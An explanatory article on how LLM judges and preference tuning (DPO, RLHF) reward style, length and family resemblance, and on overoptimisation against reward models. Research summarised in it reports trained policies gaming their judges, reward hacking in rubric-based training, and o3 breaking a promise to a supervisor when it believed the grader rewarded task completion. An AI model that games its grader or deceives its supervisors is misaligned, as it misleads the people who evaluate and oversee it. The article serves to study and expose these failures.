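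UltraFeedback, the dataset used to tune Zephyr and Tülu 2, shows how such labels are made. For each prompt, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four models at random from a pool of 17, from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each one for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving its reasons. None of these criteria covers layout. Cui and colleagues also tried to break the link between style and quality by including several sizes of the same model series, so that one style would appear in both good and bad answers.

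Lambert doubts that such measures are enough. He argued in Interconnects that GPT-4 favours length and its own style, and that most chosen answers in datasets of this type therefore come from an OpenAI model or resemble one. In UltraFeedback, OpenAI models can't have written most of the chosen answers, because a random draw of four models from the pool includes GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 only about 43% of the time. Resemblance is more plausible, because several open models in the pool, including Vicuna and Alpaca, were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

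The labels also capture a good deal of what people value. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four sets of human choices. On average, it picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tuning on this data should therefore please people to some extent, and the votes for Zephyr and Tülu 2 suggest it did.

### What the DPO loss rewards

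DPO adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. For one preference pair, with chosen answer C and rejected answer R, it is

loss = −log σ(m), with m = β × [log(p(C)/p_start(C)) − log(p(R)/p_start(R))].

Here p is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and p_start is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The margin m is their difference multiplied by β. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns the margin into a probability that C beats R. RLHF uses the same formula to fit a reward model.

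At the start both ratios equal one, so m is 0, σ(m) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer then becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, with β at 0.1, the margin rises to 0.14 and the loss only falls to 0.63. Much larger shifts in probability therefore continue to lower the loss, and a smaller β requires larger shifts to lower it by the same amount.

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

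β × σ(−m) × [∇log p(C) − ∇log p(R)],

where ∇log p(C) is the change in the parameters that raises the chosen answer's log-probability fastest. The factor σ(−m) is a weight. It starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that without this weight the model's text can degenerate.

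The loss does not include the labeller's reason for choosing C. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a training step raises the log-probabilities of the chosen answer's tokens together, including the asterisks that produce bold type and the numeral that opens a list item. If both answers contain a list, the two terms in the brackets largely cancel each other's effect on list use, but if only the chosen answer has one, the step still pushes the model towards lists.

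Preference tuning also picks up style more easily than content because the same style recurs across topics. A pair of answers about Spanish history and a pair about Python contain different facts, but a numbered list looks much the same in both, so small preferences for lists add up across the dataset. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of UltraFeedback with 61,135 pairs and found lists in 34.5% of chosen answers and 27.9% of rejected ones, a difference of about 4,000 answers.

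Lambert illustrates the result with two versions of the open model Tülu 3 70B. When asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is, the version with only supervised tuning writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The version with DPO writes a short introduction, five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. The two answers contain similar information, and many readers would find the second easier to use. This happened even though the developers used a form of DPO that corrects for length. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls length the surface feature that earns the most reward and is the easiest to over-optimise.

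### Why the penalty does not stop it

DPO's loss uses β and p_start to penalize drift from the starting model. This penalty limits how far the model moves, regardless of direction. Its effect on style follows from the exact solution of the training problem, which gives answer A the probability p_start(A) × e^(r(A)/β)/Z.

Suppose the labels imply a reward that is higher by s for an answer with a list than for an equally good answer without one. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a list by e^(s/β). If s is only 0.125, the labeller picks the version with the list 53% of the time. With β = 0.1, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, the odds still rise by a factor of 3.5, so a model that used lists in 30% of its answers would use them in 60%.

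The same factor applies to quality, but the gain is small when the starting model rarely produces the better answer. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the same bonus for a correct solution raises that to about 3.5 in 1,000. Almost any chat model can already write a list, so tuning only has to make lists more frequent. Tuning can likewise build on correct answers that the model already finds fairly often. Interconnects quotes Meta as explaining that preference training helped Llama 3 with reasoning because the model could sometimes produce the right answer but hadn't learned to select it.

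A result in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) fits this account. DPO on UltraFeedback raised one model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 8.3% to 15.5% and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 75.8% to 79.5%. In log-odds, the AlpacaEval gain was more than three times as large as the GSM8K gain. The model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, stayed at 71%.

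A higher β would restrain the style along with everything else. At β = 0.5, the factor drops from 3.5 to 1.3 for lists and correct solutions alike. According to *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty is meant to keep the model where the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety in its answers. That protects against errors in the reward model, but a reward model that favours lists because labellers do has learned their preferences correctly. It will score lists highly even in answers close to the starting model's own. Lambert adds in Interconnects that a model has enough parameters to change substantially and still satisfy the penalty on the data where developers measure it.

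### Repeated rounds and filtered pairs

Many teams run DPO several times, usually starting each round from the latest model. The penalty then measures only how far the model moves in that round. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, k rounds with penalty β produce the same model as one round with penalty β/k. Over three rounds, the share of the example model's answers that contain lists would rise from 30% to 60%, then 84%, then 95%.

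Zhang and colleagues tested this with a reward model deliberately biased towards bold type and lists. They used it to tune an 8B Llama 3 model on 60,000 prompts, either in one pass or in three rounds of 20,000. After the first round alone, the model was about as biased towards these formats as it was after the single pass over all the prompts, and the later rounds made the bias much stronger. PPO, which collects new answers and scores throughout training, also produced a stronger bias than one-pass DPO. Repeatedly collecting new answers gives the model more chances to find ones that score highly, and changing the format is usually easier than improving the content.

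Reward models also strengthen the effect when developers use them to select pairs. The model in training writes, say, five answers to a prompt, and the developers keep only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, these two are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two answers picked at random. If style affects the score, the selected pairs will tend to differ more in style too. The reward model's preferences then matter as much as GPT-4's. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), for instance, uses a ready-made ranking model, PairRM, to relabel even the pairs that GPT-4 had already rated.

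According to Interconnects, the Snorkel and Contextual models that Lambert criticised were both trained repeatedly on data filtered by a reward model. Repeating this enough times leads to overoptimisation, where the judged score keeps rising while real usefulness stalls or falls.

### How the tastes of people and LLM judges differ

The argument so far explains why tuning amplifies the labeller's tastes, but those tastes must also differ from people's to produce a gap between benchmarks and votes. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model preferences on about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where visitors had already voted. GPT-4 Turbo and 31 other models also picked a winner for each pair. The study then scored the answers on 29 properties, such as clarity, friendliness and freedom from errors. GPT-4 Turbo rated every property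 except length, which the researchers measured by counting words. As in the invented example, but with 29 coefficients instead of two, a regression estimated how much each property adds to the log-odds of winning when all else is equal.

GPT-4 Turbo appeared to penalise severe errors more than people did, so the results don't support a simple contrast between a judge that likes style and people who like substance. An answer with fewer severe errors than its rival, and otherwise equal, had a 76% chance of winning with GPT-4 Turbo but a 63% chance with people. People barely reacted to minor errors, disliked answers that admitted the model's limits, and favoured answers that supported their own opinions. The evidence that the judge is stricter is partly circular, because GPT-4 Turbo itself found the errors in the data, although the researchers agreed with 85% of its error reports.

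Li, Zhou and colleagues then tried to use these preferences to change benchmark scores. They instructed four models to show the three properties that a given judge preferred most for each type of prompt. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rates without and with the instruction. For the last column, two of the researchers judged responses to a sample of 80 prompts.

| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | People as judges |
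|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 42.7% → 55.6% | 13.9% → 13.3% | 35.0% → 38.8% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 17.1% → 31.6% | 10.3% → 11.0% | 28.8% → 28.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.7% → 42.5% | 9.2% → 11.9% | 23.8% → 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% → 81.9% | 50.0% → 50.8% | 50.0% → 50.0% |

The paper's best-known figure, a shift of 31.94 points on AlpacaEval 2, came from instructing a model, without any training, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. With GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's official judge, the largest gain was 2.8 points. The matching figure for MT-Bench, a drop of 0.59 points, came when GPT-3.5 Turbo was instructed to show the properties that the judge liked least. On AlpacaEval 2, instructions of this kind cut GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate from 50% to 22% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and to 35% with people as judges. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate rose slightly, to 52%, and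 the other three models lost only 0.7 to 3.2 points.

Li, Zhou and colleagues also used DPO, which is closer to ordinary preference tuning. They trained Alpaca-7B on about 4,000 pairs labelled according to one judge's estimated preferences. Its win rate rose from 6.5% to 17.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target and judge, and from 3.1% to 4.1% with GPT-4 Turbo. These gains are equivalent to 191 and 52 rating points. The second gain is modest, but it took only a small dataset and a single run. The experiment shows that tuning towards a judge's preferences raises the scores that judge gives. It doesn't measure how much people would have gained from the same change, because nobody compared the trained models' answers by hand.

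To isolate the effect of format, Zhang and colleagues took answers with a given feature and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of cases, the one with emojis in 86.8% and the one with a list in 75.8%. They also show two cases in which GPT-4 reversed its ranking of two answers once the lower-ranked one had bold type or lists.

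No people took part in that controlled test. The comparison with human preferences comes from counting formats in existing data, which is weaker evidence.

| Who chose | Bold type: preferred answers | Bold type: other answers | Lists: preferred answers | Lists: other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena voters | 7.6% | 4.5% | 38.8% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4 on AlpacaEval | 42.8% | 16.8% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
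| GPT-4 in UltraFeedback | 3.2% | 2.6% | 34.5% | 27.9% |

Chatbot Arena voters and the GPT-4 judge favor the same kinds of formatting, and the judge shows a stronger preference on AlpacaEval. But every AlpacaEval pair includes an answer from the GPT-4 baseline, which beats most models, so any formatting common in the baseline's answers will look like a preference of the judge.

The UltraFeedback row weakens the claim that its labels teach models an unusual preference for formatting. In both UltraFeedback and the Arena votes, the odds of a list are about 1.4 times as high in the preferred answers as in the others. The preference for bold type is weaker in UltraFeedback than in the Arena votes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring truthfulness, honesty and so on separately kept GPT-4 focused on content. When they used Zephyr, which was trained on this data, as a reward model, it did not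 favor lists and slightly disfavored bold type. One pass of DPO on UltraFeedback therefore probably produces only a mild preference for lists and bold type. Training loops that use a more biased judge or reward model are more likely to produce a strong one.

A reward model can acquire a bias toward lists and bold type from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing either from a set based on UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the chosen answer differed from the rejected one only by having a list. With about one such pair in 700, the preference rose to 71.5%, and with one in 140 it rose to 77.5%. For bold type, adding one such pair in 140 raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. These pairs have an unusually strong effect because only the format can explain the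 label. Ordinary data contains few such pairs, so it would probably take more of it to produce a bias of the same size.

The measurements also give a rough check on the invented example. GPT-4 Turbo's 75.8% for lists corresponds to a style coefficient of 1.14, and the voters' preference for lists corresponds to about 0.31. Both are higher than the 0.8 and 0.1 assumed above. With these values, the first team's tuning would raise the judged win rate from 20% to 46% and the Arena rating by about 72 points, compared with the 215 points expected from the judge's verdicts. The voters' coefficient is uncertain because answers with lists may also have been better in other ways, but the gap remains even with a much larger allowance for people's own taste in style.

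### Judges and models trained on their own family's data

A judge may also favour a model because the two learned from related sources. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) distinguishes family preference from preference leakage. Family preference is a judge's bias towards models from its own family. Preference leakage is a flaw in the set-up in which the same or related models supply both the training signal and the evaluation, so a tuned model appears to improve in ways that an independent evaluator would not confirm.

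In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for leakage by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a separate copy of a small model, the "student", to imitate each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. Their leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that rate and another judge's rate for the same student, as a percentage of the average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's rate is 10 points higher, which is 20% of the average.

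For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 28.7% on Arena-Hard and 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2, or 23.6% on average. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so leakage doesn't always occur. When the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o, the average score was 8.9%.

Those students learned by imitating the large models' answers. In another version of the experiment, the students first learned from human-written answers, and the large models only chose between pairs of answers for DPO. The average leakage score then fell to 5.2%. This one comparison suggests that a model picks up much more of a teacher's manner by copying its answers than by learning from its choices. Many real pipelines do both, as Zephyr's did with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the rater. Such a model may therefore have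 gained part of its advantage with a GPT-4 judge before preference tuning, and comparing the model before and after DPO won't reveal that part.

Style seems to account for a good part of the leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to neutralise one surface feature at a time while keeping the meaning. With Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style and to 9.8% without the original format. The judges couldn't identify their own students' answers better than chance, yet a small text classifier could tell the three kinds of student apart 82% of the time. A judge can evidently respond to traces of its own style in an answer without being able to identify the answer's source. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise found that rewriting different models' answers in a common style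 reduced judges' preference for their own answers.

LLM judges may favor text that is familiar to them. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged answers from all four, but no model judged its own. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three, and the effect remained after controlling for human verdicts on the same answers. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, token by token. Controlling for predictability removed 61% of the family effect, though this correlation doesn't prove that predictability was the cause.

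*Play Favorites* (2025) found the bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, and Llama's lift was also the smallest in Awuni and colleagues' study. The evidence that models prefer their own answers now looks stronger than it did in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight models tested on specialist medical questions ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places.

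Even a small family effect can change rankings when leaderboard scores are close. Awuni and colleagues' average lift of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in one AlpacaEval 2 top ten, where the median gap was 1.09 points.

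## What happens when a model is trained hard against an LLM judge?

An LLM judge shares many preferences with people, so a little training against the judge will often improve a model by both standards. With much more training, the easy improvements run out and the model starts to earn points for features that only the judge rewards. Lambert describes this overoptimisation as the recurring pattern in RLHF runs, where the training reward climbs steadily but results on other tests peak and then decline.

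### A gold judge and its imitation

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would be very expensive, because they would have to rate the model again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to imitate it.

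Next they optimised a language model, called the policy, against one of the imitations and had the gold model score its outputs. In real RLHF, people take the place of the gold model, and the reward model is the imitation.

They optimised the policy with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n needs no training. The policy generates n answers, and the imitation selects the one it scores highest. They measured how far each method moved the policy from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p_new(A)/p_start(A)) over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9.

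If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in the gold score closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended n to 60,000.

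Larger imitations and more comparisons both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the imitations learned almost nothing. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, which many RLHF teams rely on, did little except stop the process earlier. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the imitation's score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

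Random error in the imitation can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the imitation's score is the gold score plus noise, and the gold score and the noise vary equally. Choosing answers with high imitation scores then partly selects for lucky errors, so only half of each apparent gain is real, but the gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any the imitation saw in training. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the imitation may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping.

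More preference data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and training prompts from Chatbot Arena. They also proved an upper limit for a simplified model of the problem:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

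where σ is the spread of gold scores among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. With p set to 1 and K large, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 24%.

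In the experiments, the best gold score rose with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so the result still needs testing on trained policies and human preferences.

### Judges that reason before they score

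The reward models in these experiments output only a score. Many newer LLM judges write out their reasoning before scoring, which makes them more accurate on standard tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 paper by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, tested whether such judges are also safer to train against.

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of its scores to train judges based on Qwen3, a family of open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

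Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

With judges that gave only a score, the result resembled the one from 2022. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then dropped sharply. This happened with judges of every size, though a larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the drop. For the 14B judge, Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the gold score dropped at every strength.

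With the 4B and 8B judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7B version, they still fell, though less severely. The table compares several judges by their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, measured as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

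| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Turned down |
| 14B, score only, given the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Turned down |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Turned down |
| 4B, reasons, imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasons, imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

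Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to a downturn, while training against one of the judges with the lowest agreement did not. High agreement on existing answers is the main evidence for trusting the GPT-4 judges behind AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but here it did not predict whether training against a judge would lead to a downturn.

### A small model level with o3

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge earned rising scores from the gold judge, but Liu and colleagues found that its answers were written to sway the judge rather than help the user. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected used the same strategy. The gold judge was already instructed to give very low marks to answers crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote those instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

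The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard version 2, which has different prompts, compares answers in pairs, and in this test used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Liu and colleagues also tested a second Llama policy there, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compares two answers instead of scoring one. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The table gives the scores with style control, against Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts.

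| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 thus came within two points of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, on both halves of the benchmark. GPT-4.1 also ranked the model's answers well above its own. Without style control, the model trained with the pairwise judge scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of o3 on both halves. Style control moved it from first place to second, about as much as an adjustment for length and formatting could be expected to do.

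A plausible explanation for why the better imitations led to this is that they share more of the gold judge's weaknesses, so responses that exploit those weaknesses tend to score well with both judges. A judge that was not trained on the gold judge's reasoning probably has more weaknesses of its own, and when a policy exploits them, its gold score falls. The amount of reasoning also mattered. Policies did best with a judge that wrote about 980 tokens before scoring, and they overoptimised more severely with one that wrote about 43.

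Gao and colleagues pointed out that their experiment covered only the gap between the imitation model and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and what people actually want. Liu and colleagues nearly closed the first gap with their reasoning judges, but the policy then exploited the second. The score on a judged benchmark doesn't show when this has happened, because the benchmark's judge plays the same role as the gold model.

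### What the extreme cases prove

Giving the same irrelevant reply to every question has achieved an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the most extreme known result, and it required no training. The SimPO version of Gemma, which Chatbot Arena voters did prefer to the original, scored lower, at 72.4%.

Such cases show that a high score from an LLM judge doesn't guarantee even minimal usefulness. A win rate above 80% isn't enough to establish that a model is a decent assistant. To find that out, someone has to read the answers or ask people to compare them.

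Neither result proves that ordinary papers cheat, or that their models learned similar tricks by accident. Somebody designed the constant reply to win. Liu and colleagues did not design their policy's strategy, but it emerged after about 120 hours of training on 64 graphics processors, whereas Zephyr's training took two to four hours on 16. Of their three starting models, only Llama reached such high scores on Arena-Hard. One pass of DPO on a fixed dataset also gives a model much less opportunity to find a trick. Anyone who read a handful of Liu and colleagues' outputs would have noticed the problem.

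Ordinary overoptimisation is milder and harder to spot. The DNO model may be an example, because its MT-Bench scores fell while its AlpacaEval scores rose. But MT-Bench also uses an LLM judge, so this pattern can't show how people would have rated the model.

Better evidence comes from a newer method in which developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and an LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions and had three leading models from different families check the results. Training with weak judges produced large gains that the three models did not confirm, often because the training judge had given full credit for criteria that the answer only partly met. Stronger judges reduced the problem,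 but the answers still became worse overall even as they improved on the listed criteria. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a fixed template. Many papers have not yet established whether they need such a remedy. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) raises the question of whether its model learned to answer well or to game the judge, and says that it has not yet measured the judge's agreement with people or with other judges. Its main check is that the reward also rose on held-out prompts. This makes it less likely that the model merely memorised answers, but the same judge scored the answers to those prompts, so a model that had learned to game the judge would also pass.

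Human raters sometimes confirm the gain. In a blind comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of human annotators preferred the model trained with an automatic reward in 50.7% of cases and the original model in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. The majority of four LLM judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained model scored 71% with people and 75% with the LLM judges, so the judges overstated the gain only slightly. The test was small and the annotators were not experts, but the result is a good reason not to dismiss every gain measured by an LLM judge.

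### Models that learn what their grader wants

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. The Llama policy's strategy did manipulate its judges, but this doesn't mean the policy had any concept of a judge, since trial and error over 1,200 steps could have produced the strategy. A more capable model might instead infer what its grader rewards and aim for that directly.

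Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Telling a model what its grader wants is unreliable because the model may suspect a test, so they trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preferences as fact.

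The documents always gave someone other than the grader the opposite preference. Otherwise, a model that learned that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it, assuming users like it too. In one experiment, half of the copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other half learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, and was given a task it could finish only by breaking the promise.

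| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely during training to follow the grader's taste in harmless matters, such as single or double quotation marks, although the evidence was mixed on some tests. Its behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. On the same measure, a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its tests shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

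Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the coding and honesty tasks they tested. The grader in their documents is mostly a program that checks code, and they suggest that a model tuned on conversations might instead be most sensitive to rewards in conversation. If so, it could recognise the kind of answer an LLM judge scores highly and produce it, which would widen the gap between judged benchmarks and human votes without anyone intending it. This is a conjecture because the experiment included no chat benchmark or human voters.

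## How much of the score is length, and does correcting for length work?

A model can score higher with a judge that favors long answers by writing more. Dubois and colleagues tested this by giving several models the AlpacaEval prompts with an added instruction, either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo is the benchmark's baseline, so it scores 50% without an added instruction. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give detail. That difference is equivalent to 313 rating points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the 16 models in LMSYS's December 2023 table. Claude 2.1 scored 24.4% when told to give detail, more than GPT-4 Turbo scored when told to be concise.

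These changes came from one sentence in the prompt, without any training. A paper that reports a similar gain from preference tuning therefore has to show that its model learned to do more than write longer answers.

### How the correction works

Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate, the estimated result at equal length, by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. The probability that the tested model m beats the baseline b on prompt x is

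P = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where t = model term + length term + instruction term.

The terms are

model term = θ_m − θ_b

length term = φ × tanh(D/s)

instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The model term measures how good the tested model is compared with the baseline. In the length term, D is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out as its input grows, so an answer that is longer by one standard deviation gets 0.76 of the full effect, and one that is longer by two gets 0.96. In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients set how much that difficulty matters for each model.

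Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. They then set the length term to zero, recalculate P for every prompt and average the results.

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, an instruction term of 0 and a φ of 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so t is 0.21 and the win rate is 55%. If the answers were the same length as the baseline's, the length term would be 0, so t would be −0.4 and the win rate would be 40%.

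The length correction adjusts only the average. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that it doesn't change any individual verdict, so it can't make the judge's choice on any particular prompt more reliable.

A regression of this kind can also attribute losses to length when the answers were simply bad. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the truncated answers' losses to their length, so it predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. Another correction, which computes win rates separately for longer and shorter answers and then averages them, was far easier to game, and the same truncation raised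 its score by 40.8 points.

### What the correction changed

The table shows how much telling each model to be concise or detailed changed its score, before and after the length correction. The last column gives each range in rating points.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled, concise → detailed | Range in rating points, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% | 313 → 68 |
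| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% | 125 → 2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% | 201 → 116 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% | 186 → 107 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% | 106 → 71 |

The correction removed nearly all of the effect for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but less than half for the other three. Either the regression underestimated the effect of length for those three models, or the instruction to give detail improved their answers in ways unrelated to length.

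Correcting for length reversed some of the least plausible results on the public leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, passing tuned Mistral models from Snorkel AI and Contextual AI. Snorkel's model, in a version that picks the best of 16 answers, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and Contextual's fell from 33.2% to 29.7%. Their answers averaged 2,616 and 2,521 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline and 1,388 for Claude 3 Opus.

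Commercial models tended to write shorter answers and moved up when scores were corrected for length, while the largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Because the makers of open models often used AlpacaEval as a target, Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with the hypothesis that those models had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. It doesn't show that anyone did so on purpose, since a team that tuned on preference data favouring long answers would have got the same result without ever looking at AlpacaEval.

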